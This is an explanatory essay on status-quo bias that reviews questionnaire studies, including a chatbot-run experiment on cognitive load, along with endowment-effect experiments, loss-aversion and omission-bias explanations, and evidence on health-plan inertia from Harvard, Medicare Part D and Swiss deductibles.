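
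### Does a busy mind cling to the status quo?

People might stay with the current option to save the effort of comparing. If so, they should do it more when their minds are busy. Pilli and Nallur tested this by having the chatbot hold one of two conversations before it asked the question.

The easy conversation consisted of yes-or-no questions on an unrelated subject, such as whether the person likes pop music. In the demanding one, the chatbot described a musician who plays three shows for 2,000 units each and has four stars, then a second who plays twice as many shows for the same pay. A third played as many shows as the second for half the pay of the first, and a fourth was defined by reference to the others. People had to say which they preferred and why, and then remember the details of the fourth musician while they answered the question about the budget, the shares or the jobs. (Other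 people had the same kind of conversation about houses, banks or apps.)

People rated the mental demand of the demanding conversation at 3.28 on average, compared with 1.97 for the easy one, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also took almost twice as long to reply in the demanding one.

The demanding conversation had no detectable effect on status-quo bias. After it, h was higher than after the other conversation by 0.02 for the budget and by 0.11 for the jobs. The investments showed no bias after either conversation.

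Pilli and Nallur ran a parallel study of framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. It had 548 participants and used the same two kinds of conversation. In a question about rescuing 100 people from a tunnel, with the outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost, h rose from 0.21 after the easy conversation to 0.73 after the demanding one. In a choice between driving and public transport, with or without a note about emissions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.57. In a third question, which gave the distance to two restaurants in miles or in minutes, it fell from 0.29 to 0.14, but the drop was not significant.

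In their abstract, Pilli and Nallur write that mental load "selectively, but significantly, increased the effect of the biases," just after naming both framing and status-quo bias. But in their results table, the only significant increases are in two of the three framing questions, and they state in their discussion that load did not affect status-quo bias.

Even the contrast between the two biases is less certain than they suggest, because their confidence intervals are too narrow. For the jobs after the easy conversation, they give an interval of 0.28 to 0.64. The two groups had 70 and 51 people, so the usual standard error of h is

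√(1/70 + 1/51) = 0.18

and the interval should run from about 0.10 to 0.82, twice as wide. Their own p-value for this result, .014, fits the wide interval and not the narrow one. The same problem affects the test of whether load changed each effect. They report z-scores of 3.53 for the tunnel question and 2.29 for the transport question, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant. With the usual standard errors, these fall to about 1.7 and 1.1.

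The evidence that load strengthens framing effects is therefore only suggestive here, and the evidence that it does not change status-quo bias is also imprecise. The changes of 0.02 and 0.11 each have a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, so a large effect of load on the budget or job question is unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. Pilli and Nallur speculate that a choice between two options was too simple for load to matter.

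### Question by question

The table below gives Cohen's h, which compares how often an option was chosen as the status quo with how often it was chosen as an alternative. For questions with four options, the table gives the range of the four values. The 1988 figures for two options cover the same pairs that Pilli and Nallur used, except for the car, where they cover both pairs of colors from 1988.

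| Question | 1988, four options | 2021, four options | 1988, two options | 2026, two options (easy / demanding conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.18 to 0.79 | 0.44 or more | 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| College jobs | 0.12 to 0.74 | 0.27 to 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Investments | 0.16 to 0.57 | 0.16 to 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Car color | 0.45 to 0.84 | No consistent bias | 0.09 and −0.24 | Not asked |

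The effect on the budget question is the steadiest of the four, and the effect on the investment question is weak nearly everywhere. The job question had a very large h of 1.26 in 1988, but the groups had only 20 and 38 students. It was also the largest gap among all the two-option pairs that year, and an extreme result from a small sample usually shrinks when someone repeats the study.

The car-color question differs from the others because its bias was large with four options in 1988 but absent with two that same year. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found so little bias. The buyer can change the color just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what the other car will be like. The buyer also doesn't own the red car yet, heard about it only two days ago, and took it because it was the only one available.

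These reasons may explain why the car question showed less bias than the budget question in 2021, but it is unclear why the car question showed less bias in 2021 than in 1988. The 1988 story had the same features, so these reasons can't explain the change. Chance seems an unlikely explanation because the four-option result in 1988 was significant for every color. The order of the options can't explain it either, because the status quo also came first in the two-option versions in 1988, which showed no bias.

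### What might make some questions more biased than others

Xiao and colleagues suggest that people imagine switching costs that the question doesn't mention, such as the upheaval of moving for a new job. The investment question includes a statement that taxes and fees are insignificant, and people do show less bias on it than on the job question. But if imagined costs were the main cause, bias should be strongest on the job question. In 2026 it was stronger on the budget question, where the person answering would bear no cost from a change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also reworded four of their questions, including the airline task, to make switching look easy, and the answers did not change significantly. Imagined costs probably add to the bias on the job question, but they can't explain the bias on the budget question.

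Uncertainty explains the order better if it means not knowing what an option would lead to. The budget question doesn't include how many lives either program would save, which gives people more reason to defer to the commission's current split. The investment question includes the odds, and a buyer can see the color of a car. But if uncertainty means risk, the prediction fails, because the investments are the only options presented as gambles and they show little bias. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements to test any of these explanations.

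Another possibility is that the status quo matters less when people already have a clear preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias weakened as preferences grew stronger, and Xiao and colleagues point out that most people know which colors they like. The 2026 answers give this idea little support. Pilli and Nallur report that people clearly preferred an even split of the budget even in the neutral version, yet the budget question showed the strongest bias of the three. This doesn't rule the idea out, because a large majority can hold an opinion weakly. A proper test would ask people how strongly they feel before showing them a status quo, which neither of the later studies did.

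Changes in wording seem to matter less than one might expect. The 1988 status-quo version of the budget question described the commission as "reassessing" its spending, which hints that something may be wrong with the current split. In the later studies, every version describes the commission as "deciding" how to spend, and the bias remains. The 2026 job question adds an explanation of tenure and a list of things people usually consider in a job offer. That may have reduced the bias by prompting people to compare the jobs feature by feature, but no one has tested the question with and without the list.

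A feature of the wording that has not changed since 1988 may explain why the budget question stands out. The job and investment questions describe each option the same way whether or not it is the status quo, apart from a word such as "remain" or "move," but the budget question changes the description itself. The neutral version offers "50% to auto safety and 50% to highway safety." If the current split is 60 to 40, the same option becomes a 10% decrease for the auto program and an equal increase for the highway program. People then have to work out the resulting split and vote for a cut, so a dislike of arithmetic or of cuts would look like attachment to the status quo. An easy check would be to give the resulting split next to each change.

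The number of options is also unlikely to explain why the later results differ. In 1988 the average gap was about as large with two options as with four, so if only the number of options had changed, the 2026 figures should be close to those from 2021. The 2026 figures are lower for the investments and in the middle of the 2021 range for the jobs. The fair comparison is with the two-option results from 1988. The budget question has the same h as it did then, and the other two questions have less than half of their 1988 values.

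## Mugs, chocolate and doing nothing

The questionnaires show that people stay with the current option, but the scenarios leave so much to the imagination that it is hard to tell why. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, instead gave people a real object and let them swap it for another.

In one class at the University of Victoria, 76 students each received a coffee mug and filled in a short questionnaire. Knetsch then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to swap it for the mug. Anyone who wanted to swap held up a piece of paper with the word "trade" on it, and an experimenter made the exchange immediately. In a second class, 87 students received the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. The 55 students in a third class simply chose one or the other.

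In the third class, 56% chose the mug. Of the students who already had a mug, 89% kept it, and of those who had chocolate, only 10% gave it up for a mug. The mug's share was 79 points higher when it was the status quo than when it was the alternative (Cohen's h = 1.82). The most extreme pair of jobs in the 1988 questionnaire had a gap of 59 points.

The swap rates show the bias even without the third class. If what people held made no difference and 60% of them preferred the mug, then 60% of the chocolate holders and 40% of the mug holders would swap. The two rates would add up to 100% whatever share preferred the mug. Knetsch's rates were 10% and 11%, which add up to 21%.

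Switching costs can't explain this, because a swap took no more effort than lifting a piece of paper. Habit can't explain it either, since the students had owned their mugs only for the time it took to answer some questions. Knetsch compared whole classes instead of assigning individuals at random, but no ordinary difference between classes would produce a gap of 79 points.

### When losses count double

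Economists use the term "endowment effect" for this attachment to what people already have. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, argue that loss aversion causes both this effect and status-quo bias. People take what they have now as their reference point, so they see a change as a gain in some respects and a loss in others, and the losses count for more.

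Suppose two jobs are scored on pay and on location. Job A scores (3,1), with the better pay, and job B scores (1,3), with the better location. A loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. Someone in job A who considers job B would gain 2 on location and lose 2 on pay:

2 − 2 × 2 = −2

The result is negative, so this person stays. Someone in job B who considers job A would gain 2 on pay and lose 2 on location. Because losses count double, this also comes to −2, and they stay too. Someone with no job starts from (0,0) and sees only gains, 3 + 1 = 4 for job A and 1 + 3 = 4 for job B, so they are indifferent between the two.

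In the model, the holder of job A would switch only if job B's location score rose from 3 to more than 5, because only then would the gain exceed the doubled loss of pay. For the person without a job, any rise above 3 would be enough to choose job B. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) set out the general theory in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*. Doubling the weight of losses is realistic, since Kahneman and colleagues estimated that losses weigh about twice as much as gains for small and moderate sums of money.

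An experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University tested whether owning something makes people see it as a potential loss. Sellers received a mug and stated the price at which they would sell it. Buyers had no mug and stated what they would pay for one. Choosers also had no mug, but decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, since both would go home with either a mug or cash. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser preferred the money once it reached $3.12. The median buyer would pay $2.87, so choosers valued the mug much like buyers did, and only the owners valued it far more.

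Owners don't seem to think their things are better, though. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, half of a class of 63 received a pen. Later, 56% of them preferred the pen to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of the other students. But when everyone ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness, the pen owners did not rank pens higher than the others did. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owning something mainly adds "the pain of giving it up."

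Loss aversion should also affect people who can't stay where they are. Suppose someone's old job, which scored (3,0), is ending. Compared with that job, job A is a gain of 1. Job B is a gain of 3 on location and a loss of 2 on pay, which counts double, so it comes to 3 − 4 = −1. This person should choose job A, and someone leaving a job that scored (0,3) should choose job B. Kahneman and colleagues cite a similar question, about a trainee whose placement is ending, as evidence that disadvantages weigh more than advantages even when keeping the status quo isn't an option.

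Samuelson and Zeckhauser are more cautious. They found the bias in questions that never mention gains or losses, and concluded that loss aversion fits their results but can't be the only cause. A defender of loss aversion can reply that people feel losses without being told about them, as a buyer who has arranged to collect a red car can feel the loss of it. Still, mentioning the loss may strengthen the bias, as it may have done in the safety budget question.

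### Do people need a reason to move?

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that the endowment effect and status-quo bias can be explained without loss aversion. People leave things as they are unless they have a motive to change them, and a change that would leave them equally well off gives them no motive. This inertia matters mainly because preferences are vague, since few people value a mug and a sum of money exactly equally. Someone may be unable to say whether a mug is better or worse than any amount between $3 and $7. Within that range, people with a mug keep it and people with money keep the money. Buyers then offer no more than about $3 and sellers hold out for about $7, although neither feels a loss more strongly than a gain.

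Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could exchange it, with almost no time or effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since Kahneman himself does not expect people to feel a loss when they exchange five $1 bills for a $5 bill.

Gal also draws on a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman, who offered people a nickel to trade one item for another. Most were willing to trade for an identical item, fewer for a similar one, and fewest for one that was quite different. On Gal's account, five cents is a clear reason to trade when everything else is equal, but it has little effect when people compare unlike things, because their preferences between them are vague. Loss aversion also explains part of this result, because people lose nothing by trading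 an item for an identical one but do lose something by trading it for a different one. It doesn't explain why people would need a nickel to trade identical items.

The coin experiment shows that people with no preference keep what they have. It is less clear that this explains the mug results. If people were unsure about every price between $2.87 and $7.12, one would expect the choosers, who had nothing to keep, to settle somewhere in the middle, but their median was $3.12, 25 cents above the bottom of that range.

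Gal's reply to another objection makes the account hard to test. To allow for vague preferences, researchers in the 1990s asked people for a range of prices rather than a single one. The whole range of buying prices still tended to lie well below the range of selling prices. Gal answers that the region where preferences are vague is the gap between buying and selling prices, and that each method of asking finds the region's edges in a slightly different place. But if the gap defines the region, a gap of any width would fit the theory.

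Gal's most direct challenge to loss aversion is a test with gambles. When 133 undergraduates considered a single bet with an even chance of losing $100, the median student required a possible win of $500 to accept. Refusing the bet keeps things as they are. The same students also divided $100 between a sure return of 3% and an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. Neither option was the status quo in this task, and 23% put everything on the gamble while another 55% put in some of the money. Gal concedes that the two tasks differ in other ways, so the contrast fits the inertia account but doesn't strongly support it.

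### Did the procedure do it?

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argue that the experimenters caused the effect. A student who receives a mug may see it as a gift that would be rude to return, or as a hint that the mug is the better item. The student may also be embarrassed to hold up a sign in front of the whole class to swap it. In experiments published in 2005 and 2007, Plott and Zeiler changed details like these and trained participants in how the task worked. The gap between buying and selling prices and the reluctance to swap both disappeared.

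Later studies have mostly contradicted them. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, repeated the experiment on prices and still found the gap. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, then tested swaps outside the laboratory, using a long-running survey of German households whose members are used to getting a small present from the interviewer. This time the interviewer showed them a towel and a notebook with a pen, each worth about 5 euros, and handed over whichever one the software had picked at random. People could swap at the end of the household interview.

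About 2,800 people had either a towel or a notebook and could swap it for the other, under procedures that Plott and Zeiler had recommended. Of those with a towel, 38% swapped, and of those with a notebook, 28% did. Without bias, the two rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 66%. The towel's share was 62% as the status quo and 28% as an alternative, which gives an h of 0.70. This is much smaller than Knetsch's 1.82, and some of the difference may come from the more careful procedure. But the items, the country and the people also differed, and Fehr and Kübler cite a large study of farmers in Zambia in which such details made no difference.

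The German data offer less support for loss aversion. Fehr and Kübler measured it with hypothetical bets, asking, for example, whether people would accept an even chance of winning 45 euros or losing 25. Those who were more averse to losing money were no less willing to swap. Aversion to losing money in a bet may differ from aversion to parting with a towel, and earlier studies disagree on whether people who have one tend to have the other. Swapping did correlate with real decisions to give something up. People who swapped were more likely to move house within Germany the following year and more likely to own shares.

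Some economists have defended loss aversion as the explanation by changing the reference point. In a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people feel a loss when they get less than they expected, whether or not they ever owned it. To test this, Fehr and Kübler told half of the participants at the start that they would be able to swap. These people had less reason to count on keeping their item, so they should have swapped more often, but the effect was virtually zero. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, gave people different chances of ending up with a mug or a pen and treated the two items alike in every other way. Expectations alone did not reproduce any of Knetsch's effect.

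An average of zero could result from opposite reactions in different people cancelling out. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* reports an exchange experiment with 607 people and a preregistered repeat with 417. Some participants were gain-loving, meaning they gave more weight to gains than to losses. Fehr and Kübler found little variation of this kind in their sample, though, so it probably doesn't explain their result.

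Unfamiliarity with trading may be part of the answer. The economist John List found in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market swap as often as standard theory predicts. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish between being unsure which item one prefers and being unsure about trading itself. They made some participants complete a series of exchanges in which they had to give up what they held, and these participants no longer showed the bias afterwards. The participants could not have learned from the forced trades whether they preferred a mug, so the result points to unease about trading. Loss aversion can account for List's dealers, however, because Kahneman and colleagues expect it to affect mainly people who hold goods for their own use, and dealers hold cards to sell them.

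### Keeping things as they are or doing nothing

Knetsch's students kept their mugs by doing nothing and gave them up by raising a piece of paper, so those who kept them may have been attached to the mug or may have preferred not to act. Baron and Ritov tried to separate these motives in experiments published in 1992, using stories in which things change unless someone intervenes. The table shows what each bias predicts and what people preferred.

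| Situation in the story | Status-quo bias favors | Omission bias favors | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things change unless the person acts | Acting to keep them as they are | Letting them change | Letting them change |
| Both options require action | Keeping things as they are | Neither | Neither |
| Both outcomes are new, and one comes about through inaction | Neither | Inaction | Inaction |

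Omission bias predicted the result every time. Baron and Ritov concluded that what passed for status-quo bias was largely a preference for doing nothing.

In 1994 Maurice Schweitzer, like Baron and Ritov, found that people preferred inaction even when neither outcome was the status quo. Unlike them, he also found that people preferred the status quo when both options required action. In further experiments published the same year, Baron and Ritov found a bias toward the status quo that did not depend on omission bias. Both biases therefore seem to exist, and an experiment like Knetsch's measures them together. The safety budget question is closer to a test of status-quo bias alone, since the commission has to decide how to spend its money either way.

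Regret may be one reason doing nothing is so attractive. Suppose two people end up with the same disappointing shares, one because they bought them and the other because they never sold them. Most people expect the buyer to feel worse. Kahneman and another psychologist, Dale Miller, explained this by proposing that people feel more strongly about an event when its cause seems abnormal. People find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't, so inaction seems normal.

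Baron and Ritov asked 62 students at Ben-Gurion University to compare two investors who each earned 6,000 shekels when the other company's shares would have earned 10,000. X considered moving from company A's shares to company B's but stayed with A, while Y moved from A to B. Asked which investor felt better at the end, 68% of the students chose X and 31% chose Y. When both investors instead ended up with the better-performing shares, 58% thought the one who had switched felt better, and 39% thought the one who had stayed did. The answers were almost the same when both companies lost money.

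Acting therefore seems to strengthen feelings in both directions. That alone would not discourage switching, because the extra joy from a good outcome could offset the extra regret from a bad one. But the difference was 37 points for the worse outcome and only 19 for the better one, and the 19-point difference was not statistically significant, so acting appears to add more regret than joy. X also kept the status quo while Y abandoned it, so this story can't show whether acting or abandoning the status quo caused the regret. The 1992 experiments point to acting, since people reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that resulted from action, whether or not the action preserved the status quo.

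Some cases of omission bias are too extreme for loss aversion to explain. In an earlier study, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent it but cause some deaths of its own. Most people would vaccinate their child only if the vaccine killed well under 9 in 10,000, and these reluctant people accepted about 5 on average. Loss aversion can explain that average. If people count vaccine deaths as losses and prevented deaths as gains, and weigh losses twice as heavily, they would accept 5. But some people would accept no vaccine deaths at all, which would make sense only if lives saved counted for nothing. People became much less reluctant when they learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway.

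### When the bias should grow or shrink

These explanations overlap in the mug experiment but lead to different expectations elsewhere.

| Explanation | More bias when | Less bias when |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Switching means giving up a lot of something the current option does well | The alternative is at least as good in every respect, or people hold the item for resale |
| Weak preference | People can't tell which option is better | One option is clearly better, even if only slightly |
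| Unease about trading | The exchange is public or unfamiliar | People have practiced and can decide in private |
| Regret | People will find out how the other option turned out | They will never know, or someone else decides |
| Omission bias | People keep the current option by doing nothing | Every option requires action |

Loss aversion and weak preference are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict strong bias when the options are very different and the choice is close. One test uses the jobs from the worked example. Suppose job B is improved to (1,4), so that someone without a job scores it at 5 and job A at 4, and clearly prefers B. Under loss aversion, the holder of job A would still stay, since a gain of 3 does not make up for a loss that counts as 4. If weak preference is the whole explanation, the holder of job A should move, because the preference for B is now clear.

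The most distinctive prediction of omission bias is that people should abandon the status quo more often when it lapses without action, like the magazine subscription. Outside the laboratory, people can also stay with the status quo because they aren't paying attention or find the options hard to compare. Where there is a default, they may also procrastinate or believe that it is recommended. These causes matter little for a student choosing between one mug and one chocolate bar, but they matter a good deal for an employee choosing from a menu of health plans.

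## Health plans: staying with an old choice when money is at stake

In 1986, 9,185 employees of Harvard University belonged to one of eight health plans, and they could change plans every year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used their enrollment records to look for status-quo bias in choices that people pay for. In 1980, 62% of employees had the standard plan from the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield. By 1986 its share had fallen to 30%, mostly because of health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which charge less but usually cover only their own doctors.

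The shares changed mainly because new employees chose differently from existing staff, who rarely switched. An earlier study that Zeckhauser co-wrote found that only about 3% of Harvard employees changed plans each year, the same rate as at the camera company Polaroid.

These newcomers had no existing plan to stay with, so their choices serve as the neutral version of the question. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people who first chose a plan in 1985 or 1986 with people who first chose one in 1979 or earlier. They made the comparison within age groups because newcomers were younger and Blue Cross was more popular with older people.

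| Age | Newcomers in the standard Blue Cross plan | Old enrollees in it | Gap in points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% | 20.6 | 0.50 |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% | 20.4 | 0.44 |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% | 25.3 | 0.53 |

Existing enrollees were two to four times as likely as newcomers of the same age to have the plan. This gap is larger than the average gain of 14 percentage points (h = 0.30) that an option got from being the status quo in the 1988 four-option questions.

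Transfers were too rare to close the gap between existing members and newcomers. In the last two years of data, 3.8% and 3.6% of employees changed plans. The transfers of 1986–87 would have lowered the Blue Cross share among existing members from 31.0% to 29.2%, while 9.8% of that year's newcomers chose it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that transfers would have to be about ten times as common for the two groups' choices to match. The factor was 2 for the youngest employees, who changed plans more often, 11 and 13 for the two middle age groups, and 6 for the oldest.

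The estimate of ten assumes that existing members would want what newcomers want. But Blue Cross members could choose their own doctors, and a long-standing member may have had a trusted one who did not work for any HMO. *Switching costs, price sensitivity and health plan choice* (2002) suggests that such ties matter. It found that younger and healthier employees were two to four times as sensitive to premiums as older employees who had recently been hospitalized or diagnosed with cancer. New hires were also more sensitive to premiums than existing staff. The study counts this difference as status-quo bias, though ties to doctors could explain part of it.

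### A cheaper plan from the same insurer

In 1985, Harvard employees switched health plans at about twice the usual rate. Blue Cross had introduced a "low option" plan that year with lower premiums and a higher deductible, the amount members pay before the insurance starts to pay. Of all employees, 8.1% changed plans, and 466 of the 770 who switched went from the standard Blue Cross plan to the cheaper one. Without them, the rate would have been about 3.2%. By 1986, existing enrollees were about as likely as newcomers to have the cheaper plan.

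Samuelson and Zeckhauser think familiarity made this move easier. A member who understood the standard plan could compare it with the new one on price and deductible, but had to study each HMO to compare it with those. People may therefore limit themselves to options close to what they have. But the low option also let members keep their doctors, so the move was less disruptive as well as more familiar. The Harvard records can't show which mattered more.

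### Pension contributions

The other choice that Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied, how to split retirement contributions between two funds, doesn't involve doctors. Many American university teachers save through an organization that in 1986 offered TIAA, which held bonds, loans and property, and CREF, which held shares. Members could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost.

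Few TIAA members changed how they split their retirement money between the two funds. In a survey by TIAA, 28% had done so over an average of 12 years, 20% once and 8% more than once. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that fewer than 2.5% changed their split in any year, but the rate is about 3% if repeat changes are counted. The overall pattern of splits barely changed between 1981 and 1986, although the two funds' returns varied widely. Almost half of the members split their money evenly throughout.

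Yet newcomers and old members made similar choices. Among people under 30, 23% of newcomers and 27% of old members put everything into TIAA, the safer option. The differences were larger among people aged 60 or over. In that group, 38% of newcomers and 33% of old members put everything into TIAA, while 5% of newcomers and 11% of old members put three-quarters into shares. Old members may have kept a split they chose when retirement was far away, but this is a conjecture, and the gaps are only five or six points.

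So the pension data are equally weak evidence for and against bias, since newcomers in 1986 may have wanted much the same split as newcomers in earlier years. The survey suggests that many old members never reconsidered their original split. Only one member in three called it an informed choice, one in four called it a guess, and very few had a particular reason for not changing it.

### New staff hired a year apart

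At Harvard, at least six years separated the newcomers from the old enrollees, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than age. The economist Benjamin Handel narrowed the gap to one year in a 2013 study of a firm that changed its health plans. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), he describes two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year the premium for comprehensive insurance rose, and the other joined the year before.

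The later group saw the new premium when they first chose and were much less likely to take comprehensive insurance. Many in the earlier group already had it and would keep it if they did nothing. Because the groups were so similar, a real preference for comprehensive insurance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Handel estimated the inertia in dollars with a model that accounted for each person's health risk and risk aversion. The average was $2,032 a year. Handel describes this as the money that employees forgo because of inertia, but later researchers describe it as an average switching cost, which is different. With a switching cost of $2,032, an average employee would change plans only if another plan were worth at least $2,032 more. If the best alternative is worth $500 more, that employee stays and forgoes $500.

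Paperwork alone can't explain Handel's $2,032 figure, which probably also reflects employees who never looked at the alternatives. His data can't separate them from employees who looked and decided that switching was too much trouble, because both groups keep their old plan.

### When doing nothing means moving

To separate the two, researchers need a case where people who do nothing lose their current plan. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, found one in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Private insurers sell its drug coverage, called Part D. People with low incomes pay no premium for plans priced below a regional subsidy, and they pay only a few dollars for each covered drug. So for them, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover.

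When such a person turns 65, the program picks one of the free plans at random and enrolls them in it unless they choose another. Only 16% chose for themselves at the start, and 55% had still never made a choice after five years. Most people had five or more free plans to choose from. With five, a random plan is a person's favorite one time in five. Even if everyone assigned their favorite plan recognized it and kept it, at least 84 − 20 = 64% of people started in a plan that was not their favorite and did not choose another.

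The rule that matters most for status-quo bias applies after insurers set new premiums each year. If a plan's premium rises above the subsidy, the program moves the members it had placed there to another free plan, again at random. They receive a letter in October and can stay by paying the difference, often a few dollars a month. Members who ignore the letter are moved, so someone who has been staying to avoid the trouble of changing now has to act to stay.

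Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members whose plans had priced just below the subsidy with those whose plans had priced just above it. Insurers can't know the exact subsidy when they bid, because the program calculates it from the average of their bids, so which side a plan falls on is largely luck. Fewer than 1% of members changed plans when theirs was below the subsidy, compared with about 97% when it was above, nearly all of them by doing nothing. Only 0.5% of those who moved went back to their old plan within the year.

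The new charge might have driven some people away, since even a small price can put people off something that used to be free. Members who had chosen their own plan show how large this effect could be, because the program never moves them without their consent. When their plans stopped being free, the share who left rose by about 20 percentage points. Price can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the main result.

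A Medicare plan that loses its free status takes effort to keep, like a magazine subscription that lapses unless the reader renews it, and people let it go. This suggests that much of the inertia in health plans is a default effect, and that some of the Harvard gap may be too. But these members had never chosen the plan they lost, and people seem to hold on harder to their own choices, as the business students did with the product they had launched. The Medicare data don't show how many people would give up a plan they had picked themselves.

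### Do people act when staying costs them more?

The move led people to get less medicine. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that their drug spending fell by 6.4%, about $213 on a base of $3,329, compared with similar members whose plans stayed free. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a person can often replace one drug with a cheaper one. If all drugs in the same class were perfect substitutes, the loss would be 2.1%.

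Members were assigned to new plans at random, so some got a plan that covered most of their drugs and others got one that covered few. This lets researchers check whether people with more to lose were more likely to act. The table shows the tenth of members for whom the choice of plan made the most difference.

| | Best-fitting fifth of plans | Worst-fitting fifth of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in drug spending | About none | −$1,112 (roughly 30%) |
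| Share who made an active choice | 3.4% | 7.6% |

Going back to the old plan would have cost at most $72 a year. If people in the worst plans did nothing because acting was too much trouble, avoiding that trouble must have been worth at least $1,112 − $72 = $1,040 to 92.4% of them. It must have been worth almost nothing to the 3.4% who acted even with a good plan, leaving only 4.2% in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues consider such a split implausible. They favor the explanation that people act when something draws their attention, regardless of how much they stand to lose.

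Researchers studied 32,852 people whose health plans closed altogether to test whether some people always find choosing easy and others always find it hard. If so, the same people should actively choose a plan every time. But only 25.6% of those who had actively chosen the closing plan actively chose their next one. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the variation in attention to passing circumstances and one-third to lasting differences between people.

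These estimates assume that a dollar of drugs is worth a dollar to the member, so they overstate the loss from staying for people who cared less about some of their drugs. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also can't rule out that switching was harder at some times than at others, for example when people were tired. The members were poor and often ill, and some may not have known they could change plans in any month.

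Some Medicare members do seem to respond to money. *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (2018) describes a 2012 study by Ketcham and colleagues, in which the people who had overspent most in 2006 were the most likely to change plans in 2007, and saved substantially by switching. Since 2006 was the program's first year, these people had recently had to think about their plans, which may have made it easier to do so again.

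### Splitting inertia with a model

Most researchers have no random defaults to study, so they separate the causes of inertia with a statistical model. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) modeled the decision in two stages. In the first, people either pay attention or don't, and those who don't keep their plan. In the second, those who do pay attention compare the plans, and a penalty for leaving their current plan represents the switching cost. They found that inattention was an important source of inertia and that switching costs also mattered, particularly for people less able or willing to choose carefully.

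The stages can be told apart in the model only by using events that make people look at their options without changing how they judge them. In the 2016 version, Heiss and colleagues found that people were more likely to pay attention when their overspending was more noticeable or their plan had got worse, for example because the premium rose. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's summary of that version, removing all switching costs improved choices only moderately, and nearly a third of consumers still chose plans on which they overspent even more.

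The split is only as reliable as the assumption about why people leave a plan when its premium rises. A rise draws attention to the plan but also makes it worse, and researchers have to assume how much of the switching each effect causes. Research on California's insurance marketplace shows how much this assumption can matter. *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* ranked the wish to keep the same doctors as the largest cause of inertia, with inattention a close second. A later version concluded that inattention and the hassle of switching explained nearly all of it and that attachment to doctors mattered little.

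Models also often assume that a person's first choice shows what they really want. According to SciPod's *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, a summary of a paper by the economist Ariel Pakes and co-authors, such assumptions are often unrealistic and can distort the results. Any comparison with newcomers has a similar weakness, since newcomers can choose badly, as Swiss data show.

### Swiss deductibles

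Basic health insurance is compulsory in Switzerland, and the law fixes what it covers. Adults choose among six deductibles from CHF 300 to CHF 2,500. After the deductible, they pay 10% of further bills, up to CHF 700 a year. In practice, each extra franc of deductible lowers the premium by 0.70 francs. The table shows what a person pays for care, minus the premium saved compared with the lowest deductible.

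| Medical bills in the year | CHF 300 deductible | CHF 1,000 deductible | CHF 2,500 deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 1,200 | 390 | 530 | −340 |
| CHF 5,000 | 770 | 910 | 1,210 |

The cheapest deductible is always either the lowest or the highest. Raising the deductible by a franc saves 0.70 francs in premiums. It also adds at least 0.90 francs to the cost of care as long as the person's medical bills exceed the deductible, but adds nothing once the deductible is above the bills. The highest deductible is therefore cheapest for people with bills under about CHF 2,000, and the lowest is cheapest for everyone else.

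*Little Learning, Large Inertia* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses records of the whole Swiss population to compare people who entered the system in 2018, and had to choose a deductible, with existing members, who could keep their old one. About 70% of newcomers chose the best deductible and 11% chose a middle one. The researchers matched each newcomer with an existing member of the same sex, age group and canton and similar health. The existing members were 14 percentage points more likely to have a middle deductible, and only 6% of them changed their deductible in 2019.

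People can change their deductible and keep their doctors, so switching costs are a less likely explanation for this gap than for the one at Harvard. But most newcomers were recent immigrants, who may choose more carefully than other people, so Liu and Zou treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of inertia. They also can't see what existing members chose originally, so they can't tell who chose badly from the start and who chose well but later became healthier or sicker.

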